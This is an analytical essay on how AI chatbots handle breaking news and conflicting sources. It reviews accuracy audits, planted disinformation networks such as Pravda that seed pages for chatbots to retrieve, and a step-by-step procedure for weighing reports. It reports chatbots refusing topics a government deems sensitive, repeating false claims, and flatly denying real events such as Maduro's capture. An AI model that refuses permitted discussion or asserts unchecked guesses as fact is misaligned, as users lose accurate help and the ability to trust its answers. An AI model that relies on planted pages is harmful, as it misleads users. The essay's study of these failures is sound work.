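The scoring also made the chatbots look worse because about a third of the 1,497 errors came from answers that accurately reported a source other than the BBC. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages gave 10–12%. A chatbot that answered 10% got no credit, although nobody had checked which figure was better. These substitutions were especially common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more often than any Hindi news outlet.

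Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 hardly ever did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. They still found most of the answers through other outlets. That is enough for a quiz, but an assistant that can't open the original report will find it harder to tell whether other outlets' stories are independent accounts or copies of it.

### One false detail in the question

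Each altered question changed a single fact in a real story. For example, a BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as "six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides". The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one of the options repeated that description. A chatbot that chose this option because its words matched the article would have reported the dead as survivors. It could have caught the mistake by counting, since six friends and three guides make nine people, not six.

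GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, and its 19% accuracy was barely better than random guessing. Claude noticed the false detail in 78 of 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so in at least 32 cases it spotted the problem and still chose a wrong answer. Controlled experiments on source weighing also found that models checked a claim but failed to act on the result. Grok, by contrast, often found the right facts without remarking that the question was wrong.

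These scores probably understate how useful the answers would be in conversation. The chatbots had to choose from a list and could abstain only by selecting "Insufficient information to answer". In a real conversation, a chatbot could write "those were the victims, not the survivors", which would help the user more than any of the listed options. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, therefore treats noticing the error and answering correctly as separate abilities.

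### False claims already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat claims it has already found to be false. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

That doesn't mean their answers became twice as bad. In August 2024 the chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the time, and a year later they always answered. If every remaining answer corrected the false claim, this is what happened to each hundred questions:

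| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 51 | 65 |
| Repeated the claim | 18 | 35 |
| Declined | 31 | 0 |

Among the questions they did answer, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%. Users got more correct answers as well as more false ones. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If each correction adds one point and each falsehood subtracts one, the score falls from 33 to 30. In a crisis, a falsehood probably deserves a heavier penalty.

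Chatbots varied widely around the average. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims 57% of the time and Perplexity 47%, while Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%. NewsGuard attributed the increase to chatbots no longer answering cautiously, and said they had become more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news.

An audit from the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 shows how chatbots can repeat a doubtful claim even when the sources are respectable. A story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, a cargo airline based in Luxembourg, replied that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. But The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had already carried the claim, and chatbots repeated it. NewsGuard had rated News.com.au 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness. Under the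 Admiralty code, the source deserved a good letter for reliability, such as A or B, and the information a poor number for credibility, such as 4 or 5, but the chatbots went by the source's reliability.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a false-claim rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. The rate was 35% in an earlier audit, but each audit uses only ten false claims, so the drop could be due to an easier batch.

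NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a much more favourable-sounding result from a joint test with NewsGuard, in which six chatbots with web access successfully debunked false claims about three-quarters of the time. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each. They put all 30 questions to the chatbots in mid-July, and NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. An answer counted as a successful debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

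The chatbots therefore failed about a quarter of the time, close to NewsGuard's 28%. NPR called the result surprisingly good because it had compared the chatbots with search engines. Chatbots were less likely than search engines to leave a false claim completely unchallenged, even though a page of search results passed if just one relevant link didn't repeat the claim. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims they covered, while Bing's failed on most.

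After Russia shelled a historic monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Chatbots did much worse with the false premises about the avalanche. The monastery claim was probably easier because fact-checkers and reporters had already written about it, so a search could return a correction. Suzgun and colleagues had invented the avalanche details, so no page corrected them. A mistaken belief in the first hour of a crisis is more like the invented details, since there may be no correction to find yet.

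Under its strict scoring, NPR also flagged answers that gave a warning too late. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after two could have believed the story.

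### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact came closest to testing chatbots before anyone had published an answer. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterward. Many of the 39 major errors they found in five months concerned images, but some didn't. When reporters asked one Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, it correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as support.

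Publication often improved the answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window correctly identified it as fake afterwards. Grok corrected a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but now said in the same answer that he was not the mayor. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real.

Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were right, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google both objected that the reporters had used developer channels instead of the products most people see, and Google added that some of its models were out of date. Google also said that when it tried the claims again on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But it ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were already online,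 so the retest shows only that Gemini can find a published correction.

Models check claims much better when they have access to corrections. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best set-up scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. If, as seems likely, PolitiFact had already judged the claims, the summaries in effect gave the models the answers. This method works well for old rumours but doesn't help with one that began ten minutes ago, because fact-checkers won't have reviewed it yet.

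Answers also change from day to day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested leading chatbots with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehood in the most sensitive questions, but some presented outdated rules or figures as current. Testers who ask each question only once can't detect these changes.

### Why the results differ so much

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots with AI judges, found that 90% of chatbot answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Just under 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the election answers failed only because of bias or choice of sources.

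Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives the wider results, from 3,136 prompts to four chatbots. About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error, and the rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. The judges agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% is larger than ChatGPT's error rate, so the exact error rates are somewhat uncertain.

Expressing every result as a failure rate makes the tests easier to compare:

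| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, elections | Any factual error, bias or poor source | 90% | Several standards at once |
| EBU | Any significant issue | 45% | Journalistic quality |
| Forum AI, all topics | At least one factual error | 30% | Accuracy of whole answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, no options | Missing the BBC's detail | 29–30% | Finding a published fact |
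| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% | Resisting known falsehoods |
| NPR | Not clearly debunking a false claim | About 25% | Resisting known falsehoods |
| Suzgun and colleagues, with options | Choosing the wrong option | 4–31% | Finding a published fact |

The length of the answer also affects the score. If answers contain ten factual details each, and each detail is right 96.5% of the time, about 30% of the answers will contain at least one error. A chatbot could therefore score over 95% on Suzgun's questions, which each ask for one detail, and fail about 30% of the time under Forum AI's rule.

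Whether a refusal helps or hurts a chatbot's score depends on what the audit counts. NewsGuard's 18% figure for 2024 counts only falsehoods, so refusals kept it low. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report a NewsGuard audit that counts refusals as failures to debunk. Chinese chatbots failed on 53% of pro-China falsehoods and Western ones on 24%, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

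Newer models do better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves, because other things changed too. The cleanest comparison is within Suzgun's test, where GPT-5 beat the older and smaller GPT-4o mini by 16 points on identical questions. Turning off search had a larger effect, lowering the chatbots' scores by 31 to 46 points.

The chatbots' ranking depends on the test. Grok came second of six in Suzgun's quiz but last of four in Forum AI's accuracy results. ChatGPT's model was the weakest of the five leading ones in the quiz but by far the most accurate in Forum AI's test. The two tests used different versions of the chatbots, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer choosing a model for crisis work shouldn't rely on either ranking.

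None of these tests measures well how an assistant weighs conflicting reports before anyone knows the answer, as it must with the port explosion. Suzgun's ordinary questions require the chatbot to find a published answer. NewsGuard's and NPR's questions involve conflicting sources, but someone has already settled the conflict and usually published the result. The broadcasters' journalists could judge whether an answer conveyed disagreement and doubt, but most of their questions concerned events that were weeks or months old. Full Fact's first round comes closest because Full Fact's own correction did not yet exist, but the round has no error rate, and other outlets may already have debunked some of the claims. No test required a probability, so a chatbot that called a false claim 55% likely would look the same as one that was certain of it.

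### When assistants deny real events

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. When people asked about the capture, some AI assistants said it hadn't happened.

A model's training data described Maduro as Venezuela's president and included many false rumours about the deaths and arrests of leaders. Without a search, it was reasonable to guess that the report of his capture was probably another rumour. The mistake was to state that guess as fact. Training data that end before January 2026 can't mention the capture whether or not it happened, so the lack of any mention has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against the report.

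The question itself was evidence that the event had happened. Suppose the chance that the United States would seize a foreign president that night was 1 in 10,000, and that people are 2,000 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did happen as if it didn't. Receiving the question then raises the probability to about 17%. At that probability, the assistant should search for reports before it accepts or denies the claim.

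Many assistants decide for each question whether to search. A model has the least reason to search when it is highly confident that a claim is absurd, but those are the claims on which its training is most likely to be out of date. An assistant that hasn't searched could still say when its training data end and that it hasn't checked the news.

The European study recorded the same kind of failure on a calmer news story. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

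Search doesn't always solve the problem. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot called him the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. It had apparently found a page with the new fact but kept the old one as well. Suzgun's judges attributed 8% of the chatbots' errors to a model overriding what it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21%.

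Tests built only from false claims can't detect wrongful denials. An assistant that rejected every surprising story would have scored 100% on NPR's 30 questions, but it would also have denied Maduro's capture. Suzgun's study comes closer to a fair test because it includes true questions as well as altered ones. However, only the altered questions offered the option of abstaining, so the study can't show how often a chatbot would wrongly reject a true premise. As with tests of images, these tests should include both false stories and true ones that sounded just as unlikely when they broke. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model to challenge false premises could make it worse at accepting real news without noticing.

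### Planted pages

Some of the false pages that assistants find may have been published to influence them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which, according to NewsGuard, targets chatbots instead of trying to persuade readers directly. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024.

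The method works best on subjects that nobody else has covered, because a planted article about a well-known event has to compete in search results with pages from hundreds of newsrooms. Reliable outlets don't normally write about things that haven't happened, so a search for an invented event returns mainly the pages of whoever invented it. The assistant may then summarize those pages accurately, cite them, and still be wrong.

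NewsGuard tested several chatbots on a false story about a petition in Taiwan, asking how many people had signed a call to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek, answering in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which NewsGuard says belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites identified by the French government. ChatGPT gave a much better answer on the same subject in the NPR test, responding that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than an audited count.

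These cases show that material from planted pages can appear in AI answers, but not how often it does, because NewsGuard chose claims that propagandists were already pushing. The number of articles in a network is also a poor guide to its influence, since an assistant may never retrieve most of them.

Better evidence comes from a working paper, described by NPR, in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers where it failed to debunk a claim. Both results fit the theory, but neither proves that the planted pages caused the errors. An obscure claim attracts few reliable reports and is also harder to judge, so assistants might do badly on it even without planted pages. Researchers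 could separate these explanations by asking the same question twice and removing the planted pages from the search results the second time.

Citation counts alone also can't establish whether an answer is reliable. Forum AI found that 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. ChatGPT did so in 51% of its foreign-policy answers, the highest share of the four chatbots, yet it made the fewest factual errors overall. An answer can cite a state outlet to report what a government claims, which is often necessary in a war. NPR found that chatbots mostly cited such sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

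A government can also influence answers without planting pages for chatbots to retrieve. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the state's control of Chinese-language media, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A user who asks about an explosion in such a country may therefore get an answer closer to the official account by asking in the country's own language than by asking in English.

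## A working procedure for an assistant, and what supports each step

An assistant can handle a question about an unfolding event in eight steps. Researchers have tested some of these steps on language models. The evidence for others comes mainly from experiments on people, and one step has no direct evidence. Nobody has tested all eight together.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the question into separate claims | Tested on models, but on answers, not questions |
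| 2. Search, even when a claim looks absurd | Tested on models |
| 3. Record who said it, when, and what they observed | Tested on models |
| 4. Merge reports with a common origin | Tested on models |
| 5. Grade the source and the information | Mainly human studies, with mixed results |
| 6. Give a probability or abstain | Tested on models, but not on breaking news |
| 7. Write what is established, disputed and unknown, with the time | Human studies of the parts only |
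| 8. Revise the answer visibly | Untested |

### One question, step by step

Suppose that at 06:40 someone in the capital of an imaginary country asks, "Why did the army arrest the president last night, and should I leave?" The country hasn't had a coup in sixty years.

**Splitting the question.** The user has assumed that the arrest happened. The assistant needs to check separately whether soldiers are out in the capital, whether they have detained the president, why, and whether the roads are safe. Evidence may settle one of these questions and have no bearing on the rest. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar split on finished answers. Its program broke each answer into claims and compared every claim with every source, and models that saw the results gave more correct answers.

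The assistant should search before dismissing the arrest as a rumour. A model whose training data describes a stable country might find the report implausible, as some assistants did when they dismissed the capture of Nicolás Maduro. In the quiz by Suzgun and colleagues, search greatly improved chatbots' answers about same-day news, though the quiz didn't specifically test claims that sounded absurd. The assistant should search for neutral terms, such as the name of the palace, as well as "president arrested".

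**Recording the evidence.** The search finds this:

| Time | Source | Report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:10 | Resident near the palace | Video of armoured vehicles | Filmed it |
| 05:25 | Resident of another street | Video of the same vehicles | Filmed it |
| 05:30 | Anonymous channel | The army has arrested the president | Not stated |
| 05:35–06:10 | Four news sites | The same | The channel |
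| 05:40 | State television | Off the air | Anyone can check |
| 05:50 | President's office | He is at work and in control | Its own word |
| 06:20 | A driver | Soldiers turned her back on the airport road | Was there |

Combining records like this with a rule for weighing them made two of three Qwen models far more sensitive to how reliable each source had been.

**Merging copies.** All four news sites cite the channel, so the assistant counts the five reports of an arrest as one. Removing plain copies made the model phi4 accept far fewer false claims.

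**Grading.** The two residents have no track record, but their videos confirm each other from different positions, so the vehicles get F1 in the Admiralty code. The channel's claim of an arrest gets F3 because an arrest would fit what the videos show. The president's office might deserve a B for its routine announcements, but that record is a poor guide this morning because soldiers may control its account. The only test of such grading on a model cited here is small. When Liu and colleagues had a model assess how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand.

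**Estimating.** Suppose the vehicles alone justify a 30% chance (odds of 0.43) that the army has detained the president. The assistant gives the channel's report a likelihood ratio of 3 and the television blackout another 3. It gives the denial a ratio of one half, because the office might publish one whether or not he had been detained. The odds are then 0.43 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.93, or about 66%. Counting the four news sites as independent sources would have given over 99%. Since these inputs are guesses, the assistant should also try others. Starting from 15% gives 44%, and starting from 50% gives 82%. The assistant abstains on the army's motive, because nobody in a position to know has spoken.

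**Writing.** The answer could read:

> As of 06:40, armoured vehicles are near the presidential palace. Two residents filmed them from different streets. The army has probably detained the president (about 65%, though 45% to 80% would be reasonable), but nobody has confirmed it. The claim comes from one anonymous channel, and four news sites have repeated it. The president's office denies it, but soldiers may control the office's account. State television has been off the air since 05:40. The army's motive is unknown. A driver says soldiers turned her back on the airport road at 06:20, and I can't tell whether other routes are safe. Live pictures of the president would change the 65% estimate.

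**Revising.** At 07:15 the president appears live on a foreign channel and answers questions about the morning's events. The assistant should show the correction alongside its earlier estimate: "Corrected at 07:20: the president is free. At 06:40 I put the chance that the army had detained him at about 65%." A user who left home because of the first answer can then see what changed. The 65% may still have been a reasonable estimate at the time. No experiment has tested whether visible corrections help readers, and they may lower trust in the assistant even when it deserved that trust.

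### When to assert a claim

The answer above gives a probability for the arrest but states the presence of the vehicles as a fact. The boundary between the two depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost of asserting it if it is false, and *M* the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Asserting is cheaper when:

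> p > F / (F + M)

If asserting a false claim does nine times as much harm as failing to assert a true one, the threshold for asserting a claim is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. With the same ratio of harms, the assistant should call a claim false only when its probability is below 10%. Between those figures, it should give the probability and name the source.

The right threshold differs between users, even when the evidence is the same:

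| User | Cost of a false claim : cost of a missed truth | Threshold | What 66% means for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious reader | 3 : 1 | 75% | Probably true, but not yet a fact |
| Editor choosing a headline | 19 : 1 | 95% | Don't publish the arrest as fact |
| President's aide deciding whether to flee | 1 : 19 | 5% | Leave |

The ratios are only illustrations. The aide's threshold is so low because leaving when there is no coup means one night away from home, while staying through a real coup could mean prison. The threshold applies only to the decision to leave, so the assistant should still tell the aide that the arrest is unconfirmed, and add that 66% is far above the threshold for leaving. If soldiers start firing at cars, and leaving when there is no coup becomes as bad as staying through a real one, the threshold rises to 50%.

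All this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. The security officials in Friedman's survey were right only 57% of the time when they were 90% sure. If asserting a false claim does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, an assistant with the same bias that followed the rule and asserted 100 such claims would do 387 units of harm (43 × 9), almost seven times the 57 units from withholding them. Developers should therefore apply the threshold to how often the assistant has been right at each stated probability, not to the stated probability itself.

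### Systems built for conflicting sources

Search results can disagree because one is outdated, one is false or people hold different opinions, and each case calls for a different answer. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adapt their answers to the type of conflict. They collected 458 questions, with about nine search results for each, and experts sorted the questions into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. For example, a good answer gives the latest figure when some results are outdated and sets out both sides neutrally when opinions conflict.

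With an ordinary prompt, the models handled the sources correctly 59–68% of the time. Asking a model to name the type of conflict before answering raised this by 9 points on average. Telling it the correct type raised it by 24 points, so recognising the type is much of the difficulty. The best model named the type correctly only 65% of the time.

The gain was largest for conflicting opinions, where one Gemini model's score rose from 36% to 73%. On questions where the sources agreed, the same model's score fell from 78% to 75%. Models often hedged unnecessarily on such questions.

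These types fit a crisis imperfectly. Death tolls from nine o'clock and noon belong under outdated information. Whether the army has detained the president is a question of fact that nobody can settle yet, but the closest type is conflicting opinions. A neutral summary would give the anonymous channel and the president's office equal weight, regardless of what each could know. The set also contains only five cases of misinformation, too few to show how models would handle propaganda.

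Training can also teach a model to judge its sources. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to write notes that give a verdict on each document and name the type of conflict, then either answer with citations or refuse. They scored refusals with F1, which is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. No model scored above 0.43 before training under any of three prompts, and all four scored at least 0.82 afterwards.

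Prompts alone did much worse. A prompt that asked for reading notes on each document led to no refusals on the 128 questions that required a refusal. Another prompt, which showed worked examples of reasoning, led to between 32 and 85 refusals, depending on the model.

This result needs caution for two reasons. All 128 of those questions came from an earlier dataset that also supplied refusal examples for the training, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its style. Training also did not consistently help them reach the right answer when there was one, so they learned when to answer, which is valuable in the first hour of a crisis, but not how to tell whether the ministry or the captain is right.

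The system that Hossain and colleagues built reduced unsupported answers on ambiguous questions, but it abstained on 39% of them, compared with 25% for the earlier method. It also acknowledged and explained real disagreements more often, 51% of the time compared with 35%.

Liu and colleagues found that telling models to be balanced barely helped. They asked three models to write short reports from conflicting documents and measured the share of claims that some documents supported and others contradicted. Detailed instructions on hedging and attribution reduced this share only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

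That measure is a poor guide for crisis answers. If a report contains both "the channel reports an arrest" and "the office denies it", the program may count each as a one-sided claim, although together they describe the dispute accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the detailed instructions didn't do better. An assistant trained to lower the score might learn to stop naming its sources.

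Showing a model the conflicts in its own answer worked better. On a test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of four models by 1 to 4 points, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining the most. Where the program found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several official-looking pages supported the wrong answer. A model could easily make the same mistake in a crisis when many outlets repeat one ministry's claims.

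### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the company's intentions for its models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) reports that in the February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, while avoiding factual errors was a stronger, user-level rule. The 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, along with giving users what they need to make their own decisions.

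The rules changed twice more in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update on 18 August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the arrest assumed in the question "Why did the army arrest the president?" On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

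Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The new version of the spec does contain a principle that applies to the president's aide. A model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. An assistant that silently chose a threshold for the aide would come close to doing that. If it instead gives the probability and explains what it means for someone in the aide's position, the aide still makes the choice.

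Other developers emphasise different things:

- **Anthropic.** The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Its published system prompts from 2025 told Claude, when it couldn't search, to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff.
- **xAI.** The prompt it published for Grok in July 2025 called for sources representing all sides of current events, and told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.
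- **Google.** In May 2024 it said it aimed not to show AI summaries above search results for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter.

Anthropic's instruction on recent events would have prevented flat denials of Maduro's capture, provided the model followed it. xAI's instruction sensibly tells the model to look for all sides, but it is riskier because a model told to be suspicious of media opinions could easily become suspicious of the media's factual reports too, and in Minab those were among the best evidence. Google's approach was to abstain on certain topics. This avoids errors but also withholds help, and it depends on recognising which searches are about news. NPR's test showed that by July 2026 Google's summaries were appearing on some searches about wartime propaganda.

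None of these rules requires a time stamp, a probability or a check for copied reports. Published rules also describe how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March to measure that gap.

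Product changes can also lead assistants to give fewer caveats. In March 2026 OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary ones. Removing a warning that appears on every answer loses nothing, but the answer about the president would lose its most useful sentence if the assistant cut "the claim comes from one anonymous channel."

### Objections to the procedure

A grade or percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, and the 66% above did come from four made-up numbers. This objection is largely right for letter-and-number grades, because trained officers read the same grade very differently. An assistant should keep F3 in its notes and write "an anonymous channel with no track record" in the answer. The objection is weaker for percentages, which readers understand more consistently than words like "likely". But a percentage can still be wrong, so the assistant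 should round its estimates and show a range until a developer has checked its record on breaking news.

Caution could also keep urgent information from people. If the assistant withheld every claim below the 90% threshold, the user might drive towards the checkpoint while the assistant waited for a second witness. The threshold applies only to what the assistant states as fact, so the assistant can pass on the driver's report at once, with its source and time.

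Delay is harder to avoid. Mishra and colleagues trained models to write notes that made the output about ten times longer. Liu and colleagues' claim checks took nearly ten seconds per item in one run, so checking 20 claims one after another could take over three minutes. An assistant could send the driver's warning first, marked as unchecked, and add the rest later.

Warnings can also do harm. A 5% threshold may be right for one aide, but if an assistant gives the same advice to 100,000 residents and they all take the only road out, leaving becomes dangerous for everyone. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends partly on how many people receive it, which the formula for a single user leaves out. This is a good reason for a widely used assistant to fit its advice to each person's situation instead of giving the whole city one instruction.

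The last objection is that an assistant that grades sources from a fixed list inherits the prejudices of whoever wrote it. Even simple labels can introduce this bias. Mishra and colleagues assigned each document a rough quality label based on its web address, and they warn that the labels don't rank publishers by credibility. An assistant that used them that way could mark down the residents' videos for being on social media, even though they are the best evidence in the example.

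Without a list, an assistant still isn't neutral, because the search engine's ranking and the model's own bias toward official sources determine which sources it relies on, and users can see neither. A better list would record, for each type of claim, how many of a source's past claims proved true and how many nobody could check. An official body with 20 confirmed statements and 200 that no outsider could examine should not get an A. Outsiders could inspect the record and dispute it.
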